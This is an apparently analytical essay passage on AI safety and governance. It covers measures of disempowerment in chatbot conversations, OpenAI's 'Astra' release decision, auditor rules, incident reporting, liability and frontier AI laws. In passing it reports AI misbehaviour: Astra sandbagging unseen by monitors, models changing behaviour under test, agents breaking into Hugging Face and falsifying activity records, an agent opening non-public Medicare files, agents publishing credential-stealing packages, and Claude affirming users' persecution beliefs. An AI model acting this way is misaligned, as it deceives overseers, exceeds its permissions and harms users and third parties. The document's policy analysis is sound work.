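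The most common severe risk was that Claude would distort someone's view of reality, which was present in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% in software development. Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had happened, such as users regretting messages Claude had written for them. Sharma and colleagues found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound because people may not return to the chat to say they regret something.

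The ratings are less certain than the sample size suggests. In a validation set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, two people guessing at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. False alarms also matter when a problem is this rare. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

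In a separate analysis of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because different people were submitting ratings. Users rated these conversations more positively than average, although Anthropic notes in its summary that they tended to rate them poorly when they seemed to have acted on the advice. Developers who train models on immediate approval may therefore be rewarding conversations that people later regret.

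None of this shows how much influence people have over institutions. Someone could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values while living in a state that ignores them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment is more structural and permanent than what they studied, but suggest a connection. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI subtly changes what those teams produce, important work could drift away from human values. A study of chat transcripts can't test this hypothesis.

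Other research has the same limitation. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen reports on studies of nearly 100,000 people, which show that AI systems can influence the people who interact with them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formula for how much one person loses by relying on an AI adviser. The loss is what the person could have achieved alone minus what they can expect to achieve with the adviser, judged by their original goals. The model leaves out cases in which the adviser changes those goals, although this may be one of the main ways AI affects culture.

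Figures on AI adoption cover whole organisations but are hard to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who uses AI to write all their code hasn't necessarily lost any important kind of control. It suggests combining adoption figures with interviews, which would at least show whether people can still refuse or change what the AI produces.

### Would people notice and correct it?

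*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, objects to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. If AI replaced human labour, people would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies and land, and AI systems have no obvious need to own anything. Income would go to human owners, whose spending would continue to shape culture. Most people might lose their influence, but a small group of owners and officials would gain it. The notes estimate that a future in which all humans lose power even though technical alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is a serious challenge to that claim.

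It is less reassuring for most people. A nurse with no influence may not care much whether a few hundred billionaires still have some. The notes also accept that power could become concentrated without anyone grabbing it, because the people at the top let markets take their course. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument replied in online discussion that ordinary people would struggle to keep their share of such an economy through index funds.

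The notes also argue that people with well-aligned AI would notice that they were gradually losing power. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have truthful assistants to warn them, and would be few enough to negotiate a solution. One of the two main replies from Kulveit and colleagues is that companies and governments, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI, so aligned systems could help those organisations even when the organisations no longer serve people. An assistant under government control might recognise that citizens were losing power and still refuse to help them resist, because resistance was illegal.

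They also reply that good advice may not solve a collective problem. Suppose ten countries can each gain 3 units by handing military decisions to AI, but all ten lose 1 unit each time a country does so. Each country gains a net 2 units by going ahead, whatever the others do, but if all ten go ahead, each ends up 7 units worse off. Truthful assistants could explain this to every leader, and each leader would still have a reason to go ahead unless the others made a credible promise not to. According to the notes, such promises should hold because a few leaders would deal with each other repeatedly. This is plausible for ten countries but less so for hundreds of companies.

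Another suggestion is to wait, because a slow risk gives people time to study it and better AI to help them respond. This is a good reason to delay detailed plans only if people can rely on seeing the problem. *Policy myopia* predicts that governments will keep turning to visible emergencies while the slower loss continues, and nobody can yet measure that loss. In the tax example, waiting would also make changes harder to win, since workers have much more power to demand them at the start than twenty years later.

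Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh both describe societies that slide towards disaster with almost no opposition. He expects strikes, political movements and perhaps violent conflict, and points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise. He also expects different results in the United States, China and the European Union, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

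This is a good objection to treating the process as inevitable. But Jedlička says that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to suppress a revolt. Resistance would probably have to succeed while employers and governments still needed people's work, so the strength of his objection depends on whether people become angry enough to resist before they lose that leverage.

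### Whether the boundary gets in the way

Gradual disempowerment needs its own name because treating it as another risk could lead to the wrong policies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats it as close to loss of control, which is accurate under a broad definition. But policymakers who put it in the same category as an escaped AI system might respond with self-replication tests and limits on AI systems' permissions, which would do little about officials who legally and deliberately delegate decisions to AI. If they treated it as unemployment, they might pay people a basic income but leave them without influence.

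Gradual disempowerment is still loosely defined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers need a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. Situational disempowerment is easier to define and measure, but partly because it leaves out institutions. A field that adopted it as the official measure could get very good at studying chatbot conversations and neglect the original problem.

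Some of the disagreement is about values. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether handing decisions to well-aligned AI would be bad, since such AI might be less selfish and more competent than people. If everyone were healthy and comfortable but had no say in decisions, a researcher who measured only harm might find nothing wrong. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave most questions about power and legitimacy outside AI safety, so even their broad definition might not cover this case, though Dafoe's definition of governance would.

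Technical and institutional researchers working apart could each miss the problem. In the tax example, an AI developer would find that its systems did what customers wanted, and the finance ministry would find that revenue was still 100. To see the danger, someone would have to connect the change in technology with the change in where the money came from. Kasirzadeh similarly argues that separate frameworks leave gaps in which risks build up unnoticed, which she calls risk fragmentation. But she is discussing social and existential risks, and offers no evidence about how technical and governance researchers divide their work.

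The research so far doesn't show that the boundary has caused researchers to neglect gradual disempowerment. Philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers have all written about it within a short time. But nobody seems to have followed a ministry or company over several years to see whether its staff could still overrule the AI systems they use. That could be because the fields are separate, or because the idea is new and such a study would be slow and expensive. The study would need engineers who could trace what the AI systems contributed to each decision, and people who knew the institution well enough to tell whether the staff had really made the decision.

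## How evaluation, audit, reporting and liability draw on both fields

Some people who work on AI policy think the boundaries between fields stop mattering once a government has to choose its tools. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, made a detailed case for this. They were writing about a feud between "doomers", who fear an AI catastrophe, and "ethicists", who want action on present harms such as surveillance and poor conditions for data workers. They listed six measures that both groups could support for their own reasons:

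- more people in government who understand AI
- better methods for measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are
- independent audits
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with powers to investigate
- a duty on developers of high-stakes systems to disclose information such as internal test results
- clear rules about who is liable for harm

An auditor checking an AI model for racial bias and one checking it for dangerous hacking skills both need access to the company's systems, and neither can do the job properly if the company can punish them for reporting problems.

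One forum writer reached a similar conclusion from the EU's AI Act, arguing that AI safety and AI ethics use different vocabularies but recommend much the same policies, because both want developers to provide evidence that they have taken reasonable care. People then don't have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, since the developer of a harmless system should find it easy to show that it is harmless. But showing this requires good tests and a decision about how much evidence is enough. Without the tests, a regulator would either block almost everything or accept a completed form, depending on how strict it was. A commenter also objected that some policies help one side and hurt the other. For example, keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few companies might slow a race, but it also concentrates power.

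Both arguments are about people who differ in their worries rather than their skills. A doomer and an ethicist could both vote for an audit law without being able to carry out an audit, so their agreement doesn't show that engineers and lawyers do the same job. The list of six measures is still relevant here, because each measure needs some technical knowledge and an institution that can act on it, although Arnold and Toner weren't making that point.

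To find out whether the distinction really disappears, we can take four of these instruments apart and see who does what.

| Instrument | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation against a threshold | Test results, and a definition of how much ability is too dangerous | Whoever controls the release, usually the developer | Approval, restrictions or a delay |
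| Independent audit | A company's records, systems and safety rules | The auditor reaches findings, and the company or a regulator acts on them | A report and a list of repairs |
| Incident reporting | Logs and accounts of something that went wrong | The company decides whether an event meets the legal definition, and an agency decides how to respond | A warning, an investigation or a new test |
| Liability | Evidence of harm, its cause and the care a company took | A court | Compensation, and a reason for other companies to be careful |

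### Evaluation and the decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in place since December 2023, sets levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards that should go with each. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

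According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model called Astra after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations on further tests.

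OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September with more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found ways to take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file and to give an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and released it two days later.

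| Step | Kind of step |
| --- | --- |
| Early tests show a large improvement in hacking ability | Measurement |
| OpenAI says it can't rule out the Critical level | Judgement about incomplete evidence |
| OpenAI pauses work that lacks strong enough controls | Authority |
| Astra attacks recent V8 flaws, a browser and an operating system | Measurement |
| OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical | Judgement about whether the results fit the definition |
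| Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a test of its cyber safeguards | Measurement |
| OpenAI concludes that the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release | Judgement about acceptable risk |
| OpenAI releases Astra but limits advanced cybersecurity work to a small group | Authority |

Even the Critical finding involved some judgement. The first condition requires success against "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI seems to have been cautious, since it could have asked for more evidence before applying the label.

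The decision about safeguards depended much more on judgement. In tests where people try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, while Sol refused only 59%. This is a clear improvement, but no test can show whether it is enough. That depends on how much damage one successful request could do, how many requests OpenAI's other defences would stop when the model fails to refuse them, and how much risk a hospital or a power company should have to bear from a product it may not use.

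Some of the evidence that Astra behaves well is also weaker than the evidence that it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without the monitors noticing when testers told it to. This doesn't weaken the Critical finding, but it matters for tests of good behaviour. In one such test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. Sol tried to in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but some recent models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and this result alone can't rule out that Astra did the same. OpenAI stresses that Astra evaded monitoring mostly when testers had told it to, and that it committed fewer violations than Sol in wider tests.

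OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's system card, the document that reports its safety tests, on 22 September because it had updated some of the alignment evaluations. A better test could in principle give a worse result after a model is released, and someone would then need the authority to reopen the release decision.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, judged both the results and its own safeguards, and released the product. Its three posts don't identify who made the final decision or mention any outside body that could have overruled it. The company did act on unwelcome results, and it paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. But a competitor with the same results might have set a higher threshold. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California already requires large frontier developers to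 publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer writes its own.

The access limits also had drawbacks. OpenAI planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user might be able to review the action that caused the interruption, but in software connected directly to the model, the task would stop. Engineers can measure how often this happens, but deciding whether defenders should accept these interruptions to hinder attackers means deciding who should bear the burden.

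Without the technical work, OpenAI could have mistaken remembered answers for hacking ability, or missed the ability altogether. The test results would also have changed nothing if no one had been authorized to delay or restrict the model.

### Audits and the problem of choosing the auditor

Independent audits are supposed to stop companies from being the only judges of their own products. Arnold and Toner suggested that the US government could require certificates from outside auditors for some of the AI systems it buys. They also wanted an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit publicly traded companies.

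California has adopted something closer to the second idea. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported in September 2026 that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires AI companies to have an audit, despite the headline. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only auditors on it may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency give some auditors a higher status, as "independent verification organizations", if they show expertise in assessing AI risks.

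The law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) combines technical and institutional requirements. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they employ people with enough technical expertise and are free from control by the company they assess. It must also convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. People from both fields would therefore help write the criteria, but their contributions would still be easy to tell apart.

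An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, included a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". Before passing the bill, the legislature adopted amendments dated 24 August that dropped the commission and the instructions for the state to develop minimum and advanced standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed the amendments but still considered a separate California framework for these auditors premature.

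According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the auditor's report must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards. An audit can therefore confirm that a company follows a standard that is too weak. For example, a company might test each model for two days before release, as its rule requires, when the dangerous abilities would take two weeks to find. Judging whether the rule is good enough takes technical knowledge, and someone must also have the authority to demand a better one.

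Letting developers choose and pay their auditors also gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient. SB 813 allows auditors to accept reasonable market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing a company if they have interests that would reasonably impair their independence, and from seeking a job there during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final law doesn't include this restriction.

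These rules help with bribes and conflicts of interest, but they don't stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Suppose a company has weak controls, and two of the ten available auditors would approve them. If the state picks an auditor at random, the company has a 20% chance of passing. If the company can quietly get first opinions from three auditors chosen at random and hire the most favourable one, its chance rises to 53%. If it already knows which two are lenient, it will always pass. Every auditor in this example could be honest and receive the same fee whatever the result. A state could address this by assigning auditors or making companies disclose every audit they begin, though it would need staff to do so. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated a 2025 version of the bill would cost it $5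 million to $10 million a year.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves even more to companies. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is voluntary and has four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards.

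The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. The accord asks auditors to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could answer yes for a filter that does what its designers wanted but is too weak to stop a skilled attacker. The board committee is supposed to receive reports and make sure the company fixes any problems, but none of the four layers mentions a power to stop a release. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

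California may go further. On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brings forward much of the work on the two laws to 2027, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline for the register. The order also calls for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies to check their safety frameworks and risk assessments. Another option is a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

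California's SB 1119 already requires independent child-safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. This use of audits to address a present-day harm supports Arnold and Toner's claim that one kind of instrument can serve very different concerns. Child-safety and cybersecurity auditors would still need different tests, even if they worked under the same rules on independence.

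### What incident reports can and can't reveal

Incident reporting depends on technical monitoring, because a company can only report the incidents it detects. Suppose one company has 20 serious incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, so it reports 18. Another has 40 but detects only a quarter, so it reports 10. The second company would look safer from the reports, although it had twice as many incidents. An agency has to know how good each company's monitoring is before it can interpret the numbers, and a fine based on the number of reports would punish the company with better monitoring.

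A company with excellent monitoring may still keep the results to itself, so someone has to define what companies must report and to whom, protect employees who report problems, and have the power to investigate. In 2024, volunteers were compiling public lists of AI incidents, and Arnold and Toner wanted an official system like those in aviation and cybersecurity. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties if they don't comply.

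A useful report should lead to a change. For example, after agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to test whether later models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure. An agency told only that "an agent gained unauthorised access" couldn't have built this test, because it would need to know the task and the agents' tools and instructions. With those details, it could also have asked other developers to run the same test.

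Newsom's order also asks for advice on extending incident reports to loss-of-control events. Stix and colleagues' three degrees of loss of control could help an agency keep minor failures out of these reports. Reporting is a poor main defence against irreversible harm, because it works best when near misses are common enough for people to learn from them before a disaster.

### Liability and the cost of proving a cause

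Of the four instruments, liability relies most on institutions. A court decides who caused the harm and whether they took enough care, and may order them to pay. The Institute for Law & AI treats liability as both a response to harm and a way of preventing it, because the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. It also notes in its primer that victims bear the cost first and must then recover it through a process that can be slow and expensive.

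How well liability prevents harm depends on technical evidence. Suppose a test costs a company $10 million and would remove a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, which is an expected $20 million. If the company must always pay for the damage it causes, the test is worth buying. But if victims can prove the cause only one time in four, the company expects to pay $5 million and would save money by skipping the test. Better records of what an AI system did could therefore make the company more careful without any change in the law.

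Liability for harm from AI depends on both evidence of the cause and laws that settle who should pay. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the causes might include a model from one company, software from another, and a hospital employee who gave the agent too many permissions. Engineers can reconstruct the sequence of events, but legislators or judges have to decide how to divide the responsibility. Arnold and Toner warned that unclear liability had held back cybersecurity for decades and could do the same for AI. AIhub reports that the EU has withdrawn its planned directive on AI liability.

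California's new law, SB 813, connects liability to audits. If someone sues a company for harm caused by its AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. This gives companies a reason to pay for audits that the law doesn't require. It also makes the choice of auditor more important, because a lenient audit could help a careless company in court. A judge would need technical advice to know whether the audit had examined the part of the system that failed.

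Liability also has limits that better evidence can't remove. If the company in the example had only $300 million, it could expect to pay at most $6 million, and the test would again look too expensive. In the most extreme cases of loss of control, there might be no working court. Liability would also be hard to apply to gradual disempowerment, because a citizen who slowly lost influence over the government couldn't easily point to one company or one decision that caused it.

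### Sorting problems by who can enforce a solution

Safety and governance remain distinct in all of these instruments, but the mixture varies from evaluation, which is mostly technical work, to liability, which is mostly legal. Many problems arise where one kind of work depends on the other, for example when an auditor can check a company's rules but nobody has the authority to improve them. This makes it reasonable to ask whether policymakers should use the two fields as categories at all.

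Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde, computer scientists at Anglia Ruskin University, propose a different set of categories in the journal *AI and Ethics* (2026). They sort problems by who can enforce a solution, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new ‘four as’ framework to tackle key ethical challenges*. The last column below applies their categories to Astra.

| Problem | Question | Who can enforce a solution | The Astra case |
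| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Can people control what the system does? | Developers | OpenAI trains the model to respect limits and monitors its actions |
| Access | Who may use a dangerous ability? | Regulators | OpenAI chooses the first users of the advanced cyber tools |
| Authority | Which decisions may people hand to the system? | The institutions that use it | A company decides whether Astra may change its network without approval |
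| Allocation | Who gets the benefits, the costs and the power? | Governments | OpenAI's choice of users affects who gets the best defensive tools first |

Prakash and van der Linde separate the categories with an "independence test", which asks whether solving one problem completely would make the others disappear. Perfect control over Astra wouldn't settle who should have it. Even if a perfect list of approved users answered that question, someone would still have to decide whether those users should let it run a power grid.

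They use the categories to identify two mistakes. One is governance mismatch, where a policy addresses the wrong problem. Their example is an AI agent for cybersecurity that passes its containment tests and stops whenever its operators tell it to. A narrow safety check might approve it, even though criminals could misuse it and nobody has decided whether it should be allowed to act on critical infrastructure. The other is displacement, where solving one problem makes another worse. For example, restricting a powerful model to a few users makes misuse harder but gives those users more power.

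They think the White House accord deals almost entirely with Action and leaves out the other three problems. This fits the accord's four layers, which all concern whether a company's controls work. It also helps explain why the accord would do little about gradual disempowerment, which is mostly a problem of authority and allocation.

The table also shows a mismatch in the Astra case that the labels "safety" and "governance" could hide. Prakash and van der Linde assign decisions about access to regulators, but OpenAI made them itself. A reviewer might miss this by checking only whether the company had combined good tests with a proper decision process, without also asking who should be able to enforce the access limits.

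The framework is still a proposal that no institution has tested, and it doesn't rank problems by how likely or severe they are. The independence test shows that the four problems are different, but not that each has a single natural enforcer. A regulator that took over decisions about access to Astra would need to know what the model could do and how often its safeguards failed. It would have to rely on OpenAI's figures or hire people who could run the tests.

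## Where laws draw the line, and what that changes

Two AI policies can use the same instruments but define safety differently. Victor Zhenyi Wang, writing in Tech Policy Press in September 2024, compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill later that month. In the Blueprint, safety means preventing unintended harm, including discrimination, when people use a system normally, whereas in SB 1047 it meant preventing incidents that cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage.

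Wang concluded that a model could be safe by one standard and unsafe by the other. For example, hiring software that unfairly rejects applicants from one ethnic group would fail the Blueprint's standard, but SB 1047 would have had little to do with it. A model that treats everyone fairly might still help someone build a weapon. Both texts relied on audits, but the auditors would have looked for different things. The Blueprint recommended independent audits, and according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 1047 would have required them for the largest developers.

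This contrast is closer to the one between AI ethics and AI safety than to the one between AI safety and AI governance. It also compares voluntary guidance with a bill that would have bound companies. But it shows why people can agree on a policy instrument without agreeing on its purpose.

Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different communities can share without agreeing on its exact meaning. His example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used "safety" for concerns ranging from civil rights to biosecurity. Such a broad meaning can work in an order that gives each department its own tasks, but a company that could be fined under a law needs a more exact definition to know whether the law covers an event.

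### What four laws cover

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the term "catastrophic risk" instead. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a very large harm in one of three ways:

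- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have almost the same wording. They differ more in what companies have to do and when.

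| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Significant effects on the EU market, including through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same as California | Same as California |
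| Loss of control | In the code of practice, people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades its developer's or user's control, with a risk of harm on the scale above | Same as California | Same as California |
| Models | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California |
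| Who has the fullest duties | Providers that place such models on the EU market | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, protect models and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and audit |
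| Incident report | To the EU's AI Office without undue delay | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | To the state emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York in the Senate's version |
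| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |

None of these laws separates technical safety work from governance. SB 53, for instance, defines a safety framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". A large developer's framework has to cover both how the company tests for dangerous abilities and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the framework. This supports the view that the split between the two fields matters less once a government writes a rule.

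The state laws draw sharp lines around the size and type of harm, and small changes in wording can decide whether an event counts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared California's SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025. The New York version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An accident that killed 70 people could have met California's threshold but not New York's.

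New York then rewrote the act. According to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, the new text became law on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed with a similar law in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because companies will run the same models everywhere.

SB 53 counts damage to intangible property, so a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion worth of software could meet the damage threshold. But the law doesn't count falls in share value. If an attack cost $200 million to repair and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count.

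A limit based on computing power also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and the amount halves every year. After two years it would take 5 × 10²⁵, which is below the states' threshold but still above the EU's. For this reason, LawAI's recommendations for California, published alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, would have developers report incidents involving any of their foundation models. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to review each year, starting in 2027, who and what the law covers, but not how it defines catastrophic risk.

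### Signing one chapter of the EU code

Companies can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is for those whose models have systemic risk. It singles out four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

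By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that it supported that part but that the copyright part went too far. Meta had refused to sign.

xAI therefore avoided the code's specific promises on the other two subjects, such as filling in a standard form about each model and respecting instructions on websites that tell automated programs not to collect their content. It didn't avoid the AI Act's own duties on documentation and copyright, and has to show in some other way that it meets them. The benefit of signing is mostly easier supervision. As LawAI explains, the European Commission plans to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code and has offered them "increased trust".

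With a single chapter, xAI would have had to accept everything or nothing. Separate chapters may have led it to sign on safety when it would otherwise have signed nothing, or let it avoid copyright commitments it would otherwise have accepted, and nobody can tell which. Its choice also isn't evidence about separating safety from governance, because the safety and security chapter includes both safety work, such as model evaluations, and governance work, such as incident reports.

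### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was told in September. None of the four laws is Australian, but we can use the case to test their definitions if we assume that the same thing happened in each law's jurisdiction, the model was large enough for the law to cover it, and nobody was hurt.

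SB 53 has four grounds for a mandatory report:

| Ground | Would the Medicare case qualify? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury | No, because the agent opened a government's files and not a model's weights |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | No, unless the damage passed the limits of 50 people or $1 billion |
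| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Only if the agent also deceived OpenAI and the incident showed such a risk |

So OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report it in California. New York and Illinois use the same four grounds, so the same would be true there once their laws take effect.

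The fourth ground is the most uncertain. It excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. Some agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face falsified records of their own activity, which looks much more like deception of a developer. Even so, LawAI doubts that a developer could confidently judge whether an incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, as this ground requires.

If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in Illinois and New York. At least nine weeks passed between the breach and the warning to Australia, but OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have missed these deadlines. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. New York's can start then too, or when the developer determines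 that there was an incident. A company that didn't notice a June breach until September could therefore still report it on time. LawAI recommends that California also require reasonable methods for detecting incidents, so that companies don't benefit from looking less carefully.

The EU is the most likely of the four to require a report. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", but the Act defines that term only for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses. EU legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release and didn't adapt the definition.

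An incident is serious under the Act if it leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI analyzed the Hugging Face attack and found that property harm was the only kind of harm that could plausibly apply, and that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. An attack that only damaged software would then fall outside the definition, as would one that only opened files. SB 53, by contrast, counts intangible property.

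The fundamental-rights ground might fit the Medicare case better than the Hugging Face one. If the files had contained patients' records, opening them could have breached data-protection rules. The infringement would probably still have to be serious, and opening a few administrative documents might not qualify.

The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice does the same and gives signatories five days to make an initial report. LawAI argues that these breaches include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since the guidelines mention models that copy their own weights out of a secure environment. But neither document binds a court, and nobody has settled how bad a breach has to be to count as serious. A single agent that opened some files is a weaker case than the Hugging Face attack,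 in which around 700 agents took part.

The Act applies to models on the EU market, but it is less certain whether it applies to a model that a company uses only internally. A company could therefore also argue that it had nothing to report about an internal test model.

OpenAI has not reported incidents consistently. It told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It didn't report one in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public collection of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI found no statement from OpenAI on whether it reported the Australian breach. The unclear definition may partly explain this inconsistency.

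Even a report filed promptly might not have reached the victim. The reporting sections of the three state laws don't require a developer to notify the owner of a system that its model has entered. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the public gets only a yearly summary without names. Data breach laws might require a direct warning, depending on what was in the files.

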